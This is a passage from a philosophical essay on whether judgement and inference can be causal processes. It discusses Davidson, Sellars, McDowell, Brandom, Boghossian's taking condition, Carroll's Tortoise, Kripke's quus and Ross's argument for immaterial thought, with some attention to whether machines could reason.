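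The point about origins is fair, but how a computer works now is a separate question. People's purposes explain why the frost alarm exists, while the temperature and the wiring explain why its lamp is on tonight. Conventions give the lamp's label its meaning in English, but they do not make the lamp respond to falling temperatures, which it would go on doing even if everyone forgot what it was for.

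Reppert also argues that if any material could play the role of a mental state, as some functionalists have said, the role must be conventional, like the role of a button used as a pawn. But a functionalist need not claim that any material will do. The button can serve as a pawn because the players remember the rules and move it, while a computer component has to change its state in the right circumstances and pass the change on. Many materials can do this if someone arranges them properly, but a heap of sand cannot.

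*Causes and Reasons* (2024), a naturalist critique of Reppert, accepts his answer about computers and looks for an example that nobody designed. Birds flying between two rocks in a desert cast shadows on the sand, and the shadows match the birds in relative size and direction of flight. Brain events could correspond to things outside the head in a similar way. The example shows that correspondence does not require a designer, but correspondence is not judgement. A shadow stretched by the low sun, for instance, is not mistaken about the bird's size. The critique is more convincing when it suggests that reasoning may itself be a causal process, though one very unlike others in nature. A complete account of a belief's causes would then include the reasoning.

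Taliaferro (2025), in *The Argument from Reason Revisited*, bases his restatement of the argument on Plato's *Phaedo*. Socrates, in prison and about to die, complains about philosophers who would explain why he is sitting there by describing his bones and sinews. He says the real causes are that the Athenians condemned him and that he judged it best to stay. Taliaferro thinks our own experience of acting for reasons conflicts in the same way with any account that leaves reasons out.

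He makes a strong case against Alex Rosenberg, who writes that we are "tricked" into thinking that our thoughts about plans and purposes bring about behaviour. If no one's reasoning ever affects what anyone says, then Rosenberg's reasoning did not affect what he wrote. But someone who says that all reasoning has causes need not deny that it affects what people say. They can agree that Socrates stayed because he thought it best, and then ask what led him to think so.

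Taliaferro's reply to Anscombe also leaves open the possibility that reasoning has causes. The smallest number equal to the sum of its divisors, not counting itself, is 6, because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If a man works this out, his working it out causes him to say "6", and Taliaferro compares an explanation that omits this to *Hamlet* without the prince. Peter van Inwagen has objected that a principle of logic is an abstract object and cannot influence anything. Taliaferro answers that the influence comes from the man's grasp of the principle. But his grasping it is an event at a particular time, and nothing in this answer prevents that event from having causes or being a process in his brain.

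He rejects that last possibility because one could observe everything in a person's brain without finding a thought there. His conclusion does not follow. Someone might measure exactly how a rope runs through a knot without recognising the knot as a bowline, and it would still be a bowline.

### Why chance would not help

A gap in the causes of a belief can make it depend less on the evidence, rather than restore any grounds that complete causation took away. Suppose that the chance decay of an atom in the woman's brain settles whether she concludes that the pipes may freeze. With the same thermometer and the same forecast, she might equally have concluded that they were safe. Epicurus held that atoms sometimes swerve from their paths, and Popper suggests that the saying about necessity may have been Epicurus's main argument for this theory.

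One can put a number on the loss. Let *G* mean that the grounds hold and *B* that the belief arises, and take a mechanism that produces *B* whenever *G* is true and never otherwise. Now let a fair coin decide the outcome in a proportion *r* of cases, chosen at random. The chance of the belief is

*P*(*B* | *G*) = (1 − *r*) + *r*/2 = 1 − *r*/2

when the grounds hold, and

*P*(*B* | not-*G*) = *r*/2

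when they do not. The difference between the two is 1 − *r*. Without the coin it is 1, so the belief depends entirely on the grounds. If the coin decides every case, it is 0, and the belief is as likely without grounds as with them. At no point does more chance make the belief depend more on the grounds.

Chance can still be useful in thinking. A mathematician who is stuck may try steps at random and find one that leads to a proof. But she accepts the step because she has checked that it works, not because it came to her by luck. If the check has causes, so does her acceptance of the step, and if the check is also luck, she has no reason to rely on it. Someone who wants a judgement to be independent of all prior causes therefore has to describe a way of responding to grounds that is neither causal nor accidental.

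## Whether a reason can be a cause

Many mid-20th-century philosophers would have rejected this choice between causation and accident. They thought a person's reasons guide her beliefs and actions without causing them, because a reason is not the sort of thing that can be a cause. They took the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who told his students in Cambridge that reasons and causes are "two different orders of things".

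### Wittgenstein's two orders

In *Lectures on Philosophy*, from a course of 1932–33, Wittgenstein (1979) gives the example of multiplying 13 by 25. The reason for the answer 325 is the calculation, which justifies it. Experiments might show that a habit or a process in the brain causes a pupil to write "325", but no experiment could show that the calculation justifies the answer.

Queloz (2017), in *Two Orders of Things*, finds three arguments for distinguishing reasons from causes in Wittgenstein's scattered remarks. One concerns how we know them. A claim that something caused my action is a hypothesis, which I support by observing what regularly follows what. I need no such observations to give my reason. But a reason could still be a cause, because people can know the same thing in two different ways. For example, a woman may know who her father is and still have to guess who a masked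 man is, even if the masked man is her father.

Queloz thinks Wittgenstein avoids this fallacy because he was describing how people use the word "reason", not how well they know their own minds. We normally count the reason someone sincerely gives as her reason. Wittgenstein imagines a man who always guesses correctly what another person is thinking, and asks what makes the guesses correct. Ordinarily, they are correct because the other person truthfully confirms them. A better brain scanner would not change this, because its makers would have to check its results against what people said.

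This seems right about how anyone would first test a scanner, but people can be wrong about their own reasons. A juror who votes to convict because he dislikes the defendant's face may sincerely say that the fingerprints convinced him. Queloz allows for self-deception but treats it as an exception that makes sense only against the normal case. Still, if the juror can be mistaken, something other than his statement settles why he voted as he did, and those who deny that reasons are causes have to say what it is.

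Another argument depends on the fact that "belief" can mean either someone's state of believing or what she believes. Wittgenstein says that if he believes a theory after eating clear soup, the soup is a cause of his belief and not a reason for it. Asked for a reason, he would mention something else that he believes, not his state of believing it. Similarly, the woman in the cold room gives as her ground that the thermometer reads 3 degrees. Her believing this is a fact about her, and it would support quite different conclusions. For example, John Hyman says that my believing that the Security Services are following me is a reason for me to see a doctor.

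The third argument is that causes do not justify. A train driver stops at a red signal, and when someone asks why, he cites the rule that red means stop. A long habit or a reflex may have caused him to stop. His attention to the rule may also have been a cause, but stopping is correct because of the rule, not because he attended to it.

The last two arguments show that a ground is not an event in anyone's head, but not that grounds can guide a person without causes. Queloz grants that the driver's awareness of the rule might be part of a causal explanation of why he stopped. He also points out that Wittgenstein argued against treating reasons as causes, not against the view that giving an agent's reasons explains the action causally. One can therefore agree that the rule itself did not cause the driver to stop, and still hold that he stopped for that reason only if his awareness of the rule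 helped cause him to stop.

### Having a reason and acting on it

A. I. Melden, a follower of Wittgenstein, went further and argued that a reason cannot be a cause, because a cause must be logically distinct from its effect and a reason is not logically distinct from the action it explains. For example, when we learn that a driver raised his arm because he wanted to signal, we learn that his action was a signal. Candlish and Damnjanovic (2013) report in *Reasons, Actions, and the Will* that many philosophers were already convinced that reasons could not cause anything when the American philosopher Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963. They give Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus.

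Davidson analysed a reason for acting as a pair of attitudes, a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. A man may want to lose weight and think that exercise will help, yet go to the gym only because he likes the company. His wish to lose weight would justify going equally well whether or not it was why he went. Davidson asked what distinguishes "he exercised, and he had this reason" from "he exercised because he had this reason". He answered that in the second case the reason caused the exercise, and he challenged his opponents to give a better account of the "because".

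Beliefs raise the same question. Suppose the woman has read the thermometer and has also heard a frost warning on the radio, but has forgotten the warning by the time she concludes that the pipes may freeze. Both are good grounds for her belief, but she bases it on only one of them, and nobody could find out which by studying how well each supports it. The natural explanation is that the reading helped to produce the belief and the warning did not. This gives an account of what makes a person's reasons really hers, which Anscombe's reply to Lewis lacked.

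Davidson answered Melden by distinguishing events from the words we use for them. A man who flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler does only one thing, which we can describe in several ways. Some descriptions mention a cause. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the fire and its cause are still separate events. In the same way, a wish to signal can cause an arm movement that we describe as signalling.

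Others objected that causes involve laws, and that no law tells us what people with given reasons will do. Davidson replied that we seldom know the laws for other causes either. Someone who sees a rock break a window is certain what broke it, though he could not predict which blows break which windows. Davidson held that some law must cover the two events, but that it may describe them in quite different terms from ours. For example, if Tuesday's paper reports a hurricane on page 5 and Wednesday's reports the resulting catastrophe on page 13, then the event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but the law that covers them would not mention pages.

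*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* offers Davidson's opponents a way to meet his challenge. To explain why someone acts on one reason rather than another, Davidson would have to add that the first was motivationally stronger, and his opponents can say the same. But "stronger" cannot mean "better" here, because the fingerprints were a better reason for the juror's vote than the defendant's face. If it means "more effective in getting him to vote", it describes a cause. Until his opponents find another meaning, Davidson's account of the "because" is better.

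### One event under two descriptions

Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), asked how such causes fit into the physical world. He started from three principles that seem to conflict:

1. Some mental events cause physical events or result from them. If someone sank the battleship *Bismarck*, his decisions moved his body, and his movements helped to sink the ship.
2. If one event causes another, a strict law covers the two, meaning a law without escape clauses.
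3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

The conflict disappears if these mental events are also physical events, because a law applies to events only under a description. Suppose the woman notices the cold, and this causes her hand to move towards the open window. By the second principle, a strict law covers the two events, and by the third, that law cannot be about noticing things. Davidson held that it can only be a physical law, so it must apply to her noticing under a physical description, and her noticing is therefore a physical event. He called this view "anomalous monism" because there is one set of events, and no strict law covers any of them under a mental description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* points out that most earlier theories that identified mental events with physical ones relied on finding laws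 to connect the two kinds. Davidson's theory instead depends on there being no such laws.

His case for the third principle starts with the measurement of length. Nothing would count as measuring length unless "longer than" were transitive, so that if *a* is longer than *b*, and *b* is longer than *c*, then *a* is longer than *c*. If three rods seem to break this rule, we suspect the measurements or the rods. The corresponding requirement for beliefs and desires is that they make reasonable sense together. If a woman says she is cold and then opens a window, we ask whether she wanted fresh air or was joking before we decide that she is confused. Physics has no such requirement. Even if everyone so far who believed it was cold had been in a certain brain state, we might refuse to ascribe the belief to the next person in that state because it did not fit with the rest of what she thought and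 did.

Davidson did not claim to have proved this. He also supposed that most practical knowledge, and most of science, consists of rough generalisations that we could make exact only by changing the vocabulary. No strict law connects hurricanes with catastrophes, for example, but we do not consider the weather mysterious for that reason. The lack of strict laws therefore doesn't make beliefs special. If Davidson is right, they are special because we can ascribe them only to people we find largely reasonable.

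PhilPapers' *Anomalous monism and mental causation*, an entry in an index of philosophical research, summarises the standard objection. Mental events may be causes, but they have their effects because of their physical properties, so their mental properties make no difference. In an example the American philosopher Fred Dretske gave in 1988, a soprano's singing shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered even if they had meant something else. If beliefs are like this, the woman's belief moves her hand because of its electrical and chemical properties, and it makes no difference that it is a belief about the cold. Davidson used causes to explain what it is to act for a reason, but the fact that the belief is a reason would then play no part in causing the action.

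Davidson replied in 1993 that causation holds between events however we describe them. He also appealed to supervenience: if the woman had thought the room warm, her brain would have been different, and she would probably have left the window alone. As with the man and his hat, this does not yet show that the mental state helped produce the movement.

A more helpful question is which changes would have altered the outcome. Stephen Yablo, a philosopher of mind, described a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would have pecked at a crimson triangle too, so "because it was red" is the better explanation. Similarly, many slightly different brain states could have been the woman's belief that the room is cold, and presumably nearly all of them would have led her to close the window.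 If what she does varies with what she believes, and not with the exact state of her cells, then the content of her belief matters. The meaning of the soprano's words doesn't matter in this way, because the glass would break whatever they meant.

Even so, a belief might have its effects because of its content without causing a second belief *because* it supports that second belief. Davidson found this further condition hard to explain.

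### The climber and the hypnotist

In a 1973 essay, Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand opens. His belief and desire gave him a reason to let go and caused him to let go, but he did not do it for that reason, or even intentionally. To act for a reason, a person's attitudes must cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

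Beliefs can go wrong in the same way. A man whose pipes once burst sees that the temperature is 3 degrees and falling. The reading makes him panic, and the panic leaves him convinced that his pipes may freeze. The reading supports his conclusion and caused him to reach it, but he did not infer the conclusion from the reading. Seeing a plumber's van might have convinced him just as well.

Brewer (1995), in *Mental Causation*, discusses a case he credits to Lennon. A person knows there are five boys in a room. A hypnotist has arranged that her next belief, whatever its content, will make her believe there are twelve children in the room. She then sees that there are seven girls. Her two beliefs support the third, because five and seven make twelve, and they also cause it. But she would have formed the same belief if she had seen eight girls, or a piano. Brewer concludes that when someone believes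 something for a reason, the reason must cause the belief *in virtue of* supporting it.

Brewer does not think we can capture this just by requiring that a person's conclusions vary with her grounds, as the lamp on a working frost alarm varies with the temperature. Suppose that the hypnotist is benevolent and always plants the correct total, so that if there had been eight girls, she would have believed the total was thirteen. Her belief now varies as it should, but to her it is only a hunch, since she has no idea why it is right. Brewer holds that someone who gains knowledge by reasoning must have some appreciation of why her conclusion is right, and that this appreciation must help cause her to draw it. He calls this "compulsion by reason".

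If Brewer is right, responding reliably to grounds is not enough for judging on the basis of them. On his view, a person's appreciation of her grounds must also make a causal difference, and someone who had it while something else produced her belief would be no better off than the hypnotist's subject.

It is less clear how much appreciation people need. Few adults go through a justification when they add five and seven. But unlike the hypnotist's subject, they can count the children if somebody doubts the total, and they will give up that total if the count differs. A causal system could have this ability. If Brewer means some further insight, he has to explain what it is, and he acknowledges that characterising it is the problem.

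### The space of reasons

Sellars asked instead what we do when we say that someone knows something. John McDowell, in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, traces the image of a space of reasons to a sentence in Sellars's "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956). According to Sellars, when we call a state knowledge, we place it in the space of "justifying and being able to justify what one says" rather than describe it empirically. On this view, if we say that the woman knows the room is cold, we credit her with a claim that she can defend, rather than add another item to a list that includes her pulse and temperature. Sellars thought it a radical mistake to analyse facts about knowledge entirely into facts of other kinds, and compared it to the "naturalistic fallacy" in ethics, the supposed mistake of defining "good" as, for example, whatever people desire.

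Sellars tells a story about John, who works in a tie shop. After the shop installs electric lighting, John calls a tie green, and a friend takes him outside, where he sees that it is blue. After several such corrections, John learns to say, inside the shop, that the tie *looks* green. The light affects his eyes as before, and he still feels inclined to call the tie green, but he no longer makes the claim. Sellars thought that even simple observation reports need this sort of background knowledge, because an observer must know that her reports are reliable in the circumstances.

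Bare sensations therefore cannot justify beliefs. A chill on the skin is not a claim, so nothing can logically follow from it or contradict it. Sellars called the opposite view the "Myth of the Given".

### Excuses and justifications

If sensations only cause beliefs and cannot justify them, it is hard to understand how the world can give anyone a reason to believe anything. Davidson accepted that sensations only cause beliefs, and held that only another belief can be a reason for a belief. McDowell objected in *Mind and World* (1994) that if beliefs are justified only by other beliefs, they are not rationally constrained by what they are about.

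He agreed with Sellars that a mere impact from outside can excuse a belief but not justify it. If a tornado drops a woman somewhere she is banned from, nobody can blame her for being there, but she has not gained a right to be there. Likewise, if an impact forces a belief on someone, she is not to blame for holding it, but she has no ground for it.

McDowell's solution was to deny that experience is a mere impact. When the woman looks at the thermometer, she sees *that* it reads 3 degrees. She can also judge that it does, so what she sees can be a ground for her judgement. She does not choose what she sees, but it is up to her whether to accept it, just as John learned not to accept the look of the tie. In Kant's terms, receptivity already involves spontaneity. This view conflicts with Pippin's condition that conceptualising must at some stage be "causally independent" of receiving what the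 senses provide, because McDowell denies that there is a first stage at which the senses receive something without concepts.

Davidson's defenders may think this solution unnecessary. The thermometer causes the woman to believe that it reads 3 degrees, and her other beliefs, such as those about her eyesight and the light in the room, support that belief. Philosophers still disagree about whether this gives her enough contact with the world, but neither position requires a break in the causal chain from the thermometer to her belief.

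McDowell also wanted to explain how animals can have spontaneity. Natural science makes events intelligible by bringing them under laws, but we make a judgement intelligible by showing what reasons support it. Many philosophers infer that judging must either be reducible to something governed by laws or lie outside nature. McDowell rejects both options and draws on Aristotle's account of upbringing. As children learn to speak, they also learn to recognise some things as reasons for others, and so acquire a "second nature". Responding to reasons is then part of the ordinary life of human animals, even if natural laws do not describe it. McDowell contrasts the space of reasons with the realm of law, not the realm of causes, so his view allows reasons to be causes.

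This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only what natural laws describe can be natural, but it does not explain how a brain makes second nature possible. The lessons that teach a child to give reasons do not teach a cat to do so, and this must be partly because their brains differ. We can ask about those differences whatever our idea of nature is.

### Commitment and entitlement

Brandom gives a more detailed account of what it takes to have a place in the space of reasons. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he compares conversation to a game in which the players keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements. Someone who makes a claim commits herself to it, allows others to repeat it on her authority, and accepts that she may have to show that she is entitled to it.

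Relations between claims determine how each assertion changes the score. If the woman says the room is at 3 degrees, she is committed to its being below 10, even if she has never thought of that. She may also be entitled, but not committed, to the claim that the pipes will freeze tonight. But she cannot be entitled to say the room is at 20 degrees while she stands by her first statement. For Brandom, two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

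A parrot or a thermometer may respond reliably, but it cannot play this game, because it does not withdraw its response when faced with an incompatible claim. Brandom still thinks reliability can help entitle someone to a claim. Some people, for example, can sort newly hatched chicks by sex without knowing how they do it. Such a sorter cannot defend his verdicts, but a farmer who knows his record can infer from "he says it is male" that it is male, and so treat him as entitled to the claim. Brandom is therefore less strict than Sellars, who thought that observers must know they are reliable. But the sorter must still understand what follows from a chick being male. Brandom also doubts that everyone could be in the sorter's position, because someone has to treat such verdicts as reasons.

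Keeping score in this way does not settle why a person actually holds a belief. If someone challenges the juror, he can cite the fingerprints, explain how they support his verdict and accept its consequences. He does everything the game requires, even though he voted as he did because he disliked someone's face. To distinguish him from an honest juror, the other players would have to ask what led him to his vote, and Davidson introduced causes to answer that question.

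### Whether one kind of account must explain the other

All four philosophers support independence of description, and none of them requires a gap in the causes of a judgement. Their conditions for judging concern what a thinker can do and how she came to be able to do it. These conditions don't exclude a system merely because its states have causes.

Some philosophers doubt that one can stop there. If mental facts depend on physical ones, reductionists want to know why a particular physical condition amounts to a particular belief. They hope to explain what a belief is about by its causal history or biological function, and what justifies it by the reliability of the process that produced it. Davidson's argument about rationality makes strict laws connecting brain states with beliefs unlikely, but explanations do not always need strict laws. Geologists explain how mountains formed without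 them. The British philosopher Jennifer Hornsby defends Davidson's side. She writes for readers who accept his view that no strict laws govern the mental, but who have come to doubt, because of his critics, that one can reject both reduction and Descartes's immaterial mind.

One can also explain causes in terms of reasons, rather than reasons in terms of causes. A physiologist must be able to justify the claims in her record, so anyone who gives a causal account is already giving and asking for reasons. Brandom, following Sellars, adds that we use words such as "cause" and "necessarily" to express which inferences we accept. This may be right about how people come to understand causes, but it does not make the causes depend on reasoners, since rivers wore down rocks before anybody judged that they did.

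Wittgenstein's multiplication suggests that the two kinds of explanation can be largely independent. Someone enters 13 × 25 into a pocket calculator, and it shows 325. Arithmetic explains why 325 is correct, and the circuits explain why the figures light up. Neither explanation depends on the other. But both are needed to explain why a device that works only by physical laws shows the correct product so reliably. Arithmetic alone can't explain this, because 13 × 25 is 325 even when the calculator is broken. Nor can a list of currents, because it doesn't include whether the product is correct. An engineer has to show that the circuits turn states that stand for 13 and 25 into a state that stands for their product.

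The same question arises about the woman's brain. If her conclusions usually follow from her grounds, and not by luck, something about how her brain works must explain why. Such an explanation assumes the standards of good reasoning and does not reduce them to physiology. It also does not explain what makes her state a judgement, because the calculator's answers agree with arithmetic at least as well as hers do.

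## What inferring and following a rule require

A person who gives grounds for a judgement has usually inferred it from other things she believes. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) asks what this involves, starting with an example. A man wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so he concludes that the streets are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. The inference takes him almost no effort, but it is still something he does, whereas the processing by which people see that one object is further away than another just happens in them.

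### The taking condition

The man's first two beliefs presumably help to cause the third, but Boghossian denies that this is enough for inference. In his example, whenever a habitual depressive thinks "I am having so much fun", this makes him think "Yet there is so much suffering in the world". The earlier cases of wrongly caused beliefs involved panic or a hypnotist, but neither comes between these two thoughts. As Shea remarks, the first thought leads to the second because of what they are about. Yet the depressive does not infer from his own enjoyment that people suffer.

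Boghossian thinks this is because the depressive does not regard his fun as evidence of anything. To infer, he says, a thinker must take his premises to support his conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of that. He calls this the "taking condition", and it comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who described inferring as judging because one is aware that other truths justify the judgement. Boghossian weakened Frege's wording to allow for false premises and bad reasoning.

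The man who thinks about the streets meets the condition because he sees that they must be wet if his premises are true. The depressive could meet it too. If he believed that one person's pleasure always causes someone else pain, he might take the fact that he is having fun to show that others are suffering. He would then be inferring, though from a silly premise, and the same two sentences might run through his head as before.

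The condition also explains why some inferences seem impossible. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but hardly anyone could infer it directly from them, because without the long proof nobody can see that they support it. And it explains why a mathematician worries when someone shows that her conclusion is only probable given her premises, while a scientist may not, since the two took their premises to support their conclusions in different ways.

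The taking condition makes more exact Pippin's complaint that a causal system never takes one representation to bear on another, but it does not require an inference to be free of causes. The "because" in the condition is causal, and Boghossian says that causation is part of the idea of a person's reason. He uses this against the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's suggestion that premises are someone's reasons if he would cite them when asked. Boghossian replies that what a person would say may be very good evidence of his reasons, but cannot make the premises his reasons.

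Some philosophers think the condition is too strict. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, argues that people regularly draw inferences without representing what they are responding to or why. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot plausibly account for all the knowledge people ordinarily think they have by inference. If they are right, a machine could infer without taking its premises to support its conclusion.

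Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, defends the condition by appealing to blame. We may blame someone who reasons badly for being hasty or biased, whereas misreading a friend's face is more like experiencing an optical illusion. This is a good reason to distinguish two kinds of process, whether or not both count as inference. The argument about machines concerns the kind people can be asked to answer for, so it matters whether a causal system could meet the condition.

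### Achilles' notebook

The obvious way to understand "taking" is as a belief that the premises support the conclusion. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), showed what is wrong with this. Carroll, the author of the Alice books, imagined a Tortoise who accepts two premises and challenges Achilles to make him accept the conclusion. Boghossian's example can replace the geometrical one that Carroll used:

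- A: It rained last night.
- B: If it rained last night, the streets are wet.
- Z: The streets are wet.

In Carroll's dialogue, the Tortoise grants A and B but not Z. Achilles therefore asks him to grant a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs him to grant D, that if A and B and C are true, Z must be true, and after that a similar statement, E. Months later, the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

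Each entry gives the Tortoise another premise, but he still has to draw a conclusion from it. If taking A and B to support Z meant accepting C as a premise, he would still have to infer Z from A, B and C, and this further inference would need its own act of taking.

Boghossian objects to the reply that C is a background belief and not a premise. He argues that a thinker bases her conclusion on her premises and not on her background beliefs, and that an account of inference is supposed to explain basing. Matthew Boyle, in a commentary published with Valaris's paper, adds that if the beliefs A and B can cause the belief Z in the wrong way, so can A, B and C together.

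Another worry is that children seem to reason even though they may have no idea of a premise or of one statement's following from another. For example, a boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree, thinks that nobody hiding behind the tree would leave a bicycle in front of it, and concludes that his friend is behind the hedge. This counts against an argument by the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, which Boghossian quotes. Pettit argues that certain robots cannot reason because they cannot ask themselves whether their beliefs are consistent and let the answer guide what they believe. Even if Pettit is right, his argument applies only to robots that lack this ability and does not show that no robot could have it.

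### Ways to stop the regress

The depressive's case shows that one thought can lead to another without the thinker making an inference, and Carroll's dialogue shows that adding a belief does not turn this into an inference. Wright (2012) concludes that philosophers should drop the taking condition. Those who keep it need to explain how a thinker can take premises to support a conclusion without making a further inference.

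Boghossian hoped to explain inference as a kind of rule-following. A woman who follows a rule of answering every email as soon as it arrives treats the arrival of an email as a reason to answer. Perhaps reasoners similarly follow the rule of modus ponens, which takes them from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". But the woman seems to follow her rule by understanding it, noticing that an email has arrived, and concluding that she must answer. Following a rule would then require an inference, and inferring would require following a rule, so nobody could begin to do either.

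Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, tries to end the regress with dispositions. He agrees that a bare disposition to move from some beliefs to another is not reasoning. On his view, a person follows a rule when she acts on a disposition both to do something and for it to seem right to her relative to that rule. It seems right only if she is open to correction, so that it would stop seeming right if she checked it and found a mistake. For example, someone who immediately answers "54" when asked for nine times six could check the answer by subtracting 6 from 60, but she would have nothing to check if she had picked 54 as a random number.

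This distinguishes the depressive from the man who thinks about the streets. The depressive's thought of suffering does not result from a rule that he might have misapplied. Broome adds that if a person is disposed to believe a conclusion when she believes the premises, and this seems right to her, she thereby implicitly takes the premises to support it. She needs no further belief, so Achilles would have no further premise to write down.

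Valaris objects to views of this kind with the case of Tom, who thinks that certain spots on a face are the mark of a demon and mean that death is near. Tom sees such spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots really are a sign of advanced disease, and it seems to Tom that they support his conclusion, but his belief is unjustified. Valaris infers that taking must be something we can assess as rational or irrational, which a mere seeming is not. Broome can reply that Tom does reason, though badly, since Broome is explaining what reasoning is, not what makes it good.

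A causal system could meet Broome's requirement. He says that causal processes below the level of the person determine what seems right to her, and compares them to the processes that move her fingers when she signs a letter. It is less certain that a machine could meet the requirement just by being ready to check and withdraw its results. Broome says that seeming right "either consists in, or is manifested by" a complex disposition. If it consists in the disposition, then things seem right to any machine that has the disposition. If the disposition only manifests it, a machine might withdraw its mistakes even though nothing had ever seemed right to it.

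Boghossian prefers to treat following a rule as a primitive, meaning that it cannot be explained in other terms. He rejects explaining it by a person's dispositions, because the rule she follows is supposed to explain why she has them. He also rejects explaining it by an unconscious mechanism that encodes the rule, because this would leave out reasoning in which a person can become aware of why she moves from one belief to the next. He suggests that reasoning may be as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as consciousness is.

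The argument does not fully support that suggestion. If nobody can define rule-following in other terms, then we cannot tell whether a machine follows rules by comparing it with a definition, but some physical systems might still follow them. We would have to judge machines as we judge people, by what they do and how they respond to correction, and Boghossian's view does not imply what we would find.

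Boyle thinks it is a mistake to look for an extra state. On his view, to take premises to support a conclusion is to think in a certain manner. He says that rational animals believe things "comprehendingly", and the adverb does not name a second thought. Similarly, someone who walks carefully is not doing two things, walking and taking care. Boyle admits that he has no account of what this manner of thinking is. In *‘Making up Your Mind’ and the Activity of Reason* (2011) he had argued that a rational creature's beliefs are themselves "acts of reason", not just states produced by earlier deliberation.

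The German philosopher Sebastian Rödl develops a similar idea. He holds that making a judgement and thinking it valid are one act of mind, and that to judge that things are so is to understand oneself as judging it. If he is right, a person does not need to approve an inference after making it, because approving it was part of making it.

Marcus's *Precis of Belief, Inference, and the Self-Conscious Mind* applies this kind of view to the Tortoise. In one example, Marcus finds more money missing from his wallet and concludes, unwillingly, that his son is stealing again. On Marcus's view, someone who sees that q follows from his beliefs, and will not give them up, already believes q in seeing this. When people fail to draw such a conclusion, Marcus says, they have not put their beliefs together. For example, a man who has repressed the memory of his traumatic childhood may believe that people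 with traumatic childhoods should seek counselling without concluding that he should. The Tortoise has also failed to put his beliefs together, though he pretends that he lacks a further piece of information.

Marcus holds that beliefs are together in a mind when their owner can say that he holds them without first observing himself. A machine that drew conclusions in one component and recorded them in another would not obviously meet this condition, because its record of a conclusion would be a separate state that might be missing or wrong. But the condition does not rule out causes. Repression is presumably a cause that keeps beliefs apart, and if so, other causes may bring them together. Boyle, Rödl and Marcus require a certain unity between a judgement and the thinker's awareness of it, and they would need a further argument to show that no causal system could have that unity.

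### Plus and quus

Boghossian waived one difficulty about rules, which is how there can be a fact about which rule someone is following. The American philosopher Saul Kripke raised it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), in connection with people who add. It is easier to state for a pocket calculator. Suppose that a calculator has never had to deal with a number as large as 57. Its owner has entered 13 + 25 and got 38, entered 7 + 5 and got 12, and so on. All its answers are correct sums. They also fit a function that Kripke called "quus":

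*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Addition gives 125 for 68 and 57, whereas quus gives 5. If the owner enters 68 + 57 and the calculator shows 125, it was not computing quus. But it may be computing a function that departs from addition at 69 instead of 57. After any finite number of sums, one can choose a number *N* larger than every number entered and define a function that agrees with addition when both numbers are below *N* and gives 5 otherwise. Infinitely many such functions fit the calculator's record.

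The calculator's dispositions are limited, as its past outputs are, so the problem remains even if we make the natural reply that what it *would* show matters too, not just what it has shown. If it has room for eight digits, it shows an error message for 60,000,000 + 50,000,000. Strictly, its dispositions fit a function that stops at 99,999,999 better than they fit addition, which has no largest sum.

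Breakdowns cause more trouble. Suppose a worn contact makes the calculator fail to carry the 1, so that it is now disposed to show 75 for 48 + 37. If its dispositions determine which function it computes, then 75 is the right value, and the calculator can never make a mistake. We could say that it computes what it would show in good working order, but then we have to say what good working order is. If we mean the condition in which it gives correct sums, we have assumed that it is an adding machine.

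Broome suggests that an answer is right, relative to the rule a person is following, if it would generally go on seeming right to her after several checks. Someone who says that 68 + 57 is 115 but finds 125 whenever she checks has therefore made a mistake by her own rule. This account deals with slips, but not with errors that she would repeat however often she checked, or with numbers too long for her to check. Båve still defends the general approach in *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, explaining meaning by what people would do in various circumstances, for example how they would infer.

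### Ross's argument

Kripke thought that his examples led to the sceptical conclusion that no fact settles which function is in play. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, drew a different conclusion, that people do add and that adding is therefore not a physical process. His argument has this structure:

1. Some thinking has one definite form. When a person adds, what she does on that single occasion is adding, and not some function that would give different results elsewhere.
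2. No physical process has one definite form in this sense, because each fits incompatible functions equally well.
3. A process that fits incompatible functions equally well carries out none of them. At most it simulates them.
4. Therefore, some thinking is not wholly a physical process.

Ross defends premise 1 by appeal to valid reasoning. A person who reasons by modus ponens uses a form that can never lead from truths to a falsehood, whatever "p" and "q" stand for. If her reasoning were equally a case of some other form that sometimes does, valid reasoning would be no different from invalid reasoning. Ross also replies to the objection that people only simulate adding, much as doors are only roughly rectangular. Anyone who raises it must have a definite thought of the adding that people supposedly fail to do, Ross argues, and that thought would itself have the definiteness in dispute.

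For premise 2, Ross relies on examples like quus. Such a function may give different results from addition only after the machine has ceased to exist, or after the end of the universe. Running the machine for ever would not settle which function it computes, because two functions can agree on all even numbers and differ on odd ones. Ross allows that nature contains definite structures such as benzene rings, but their descriptions mention particular kinds of atoms, whereas addition is the same whatever carries it out. He extends the argument to functionalism because he thinks a pattern among brain states fits incompatible functions just as the states themselves do.

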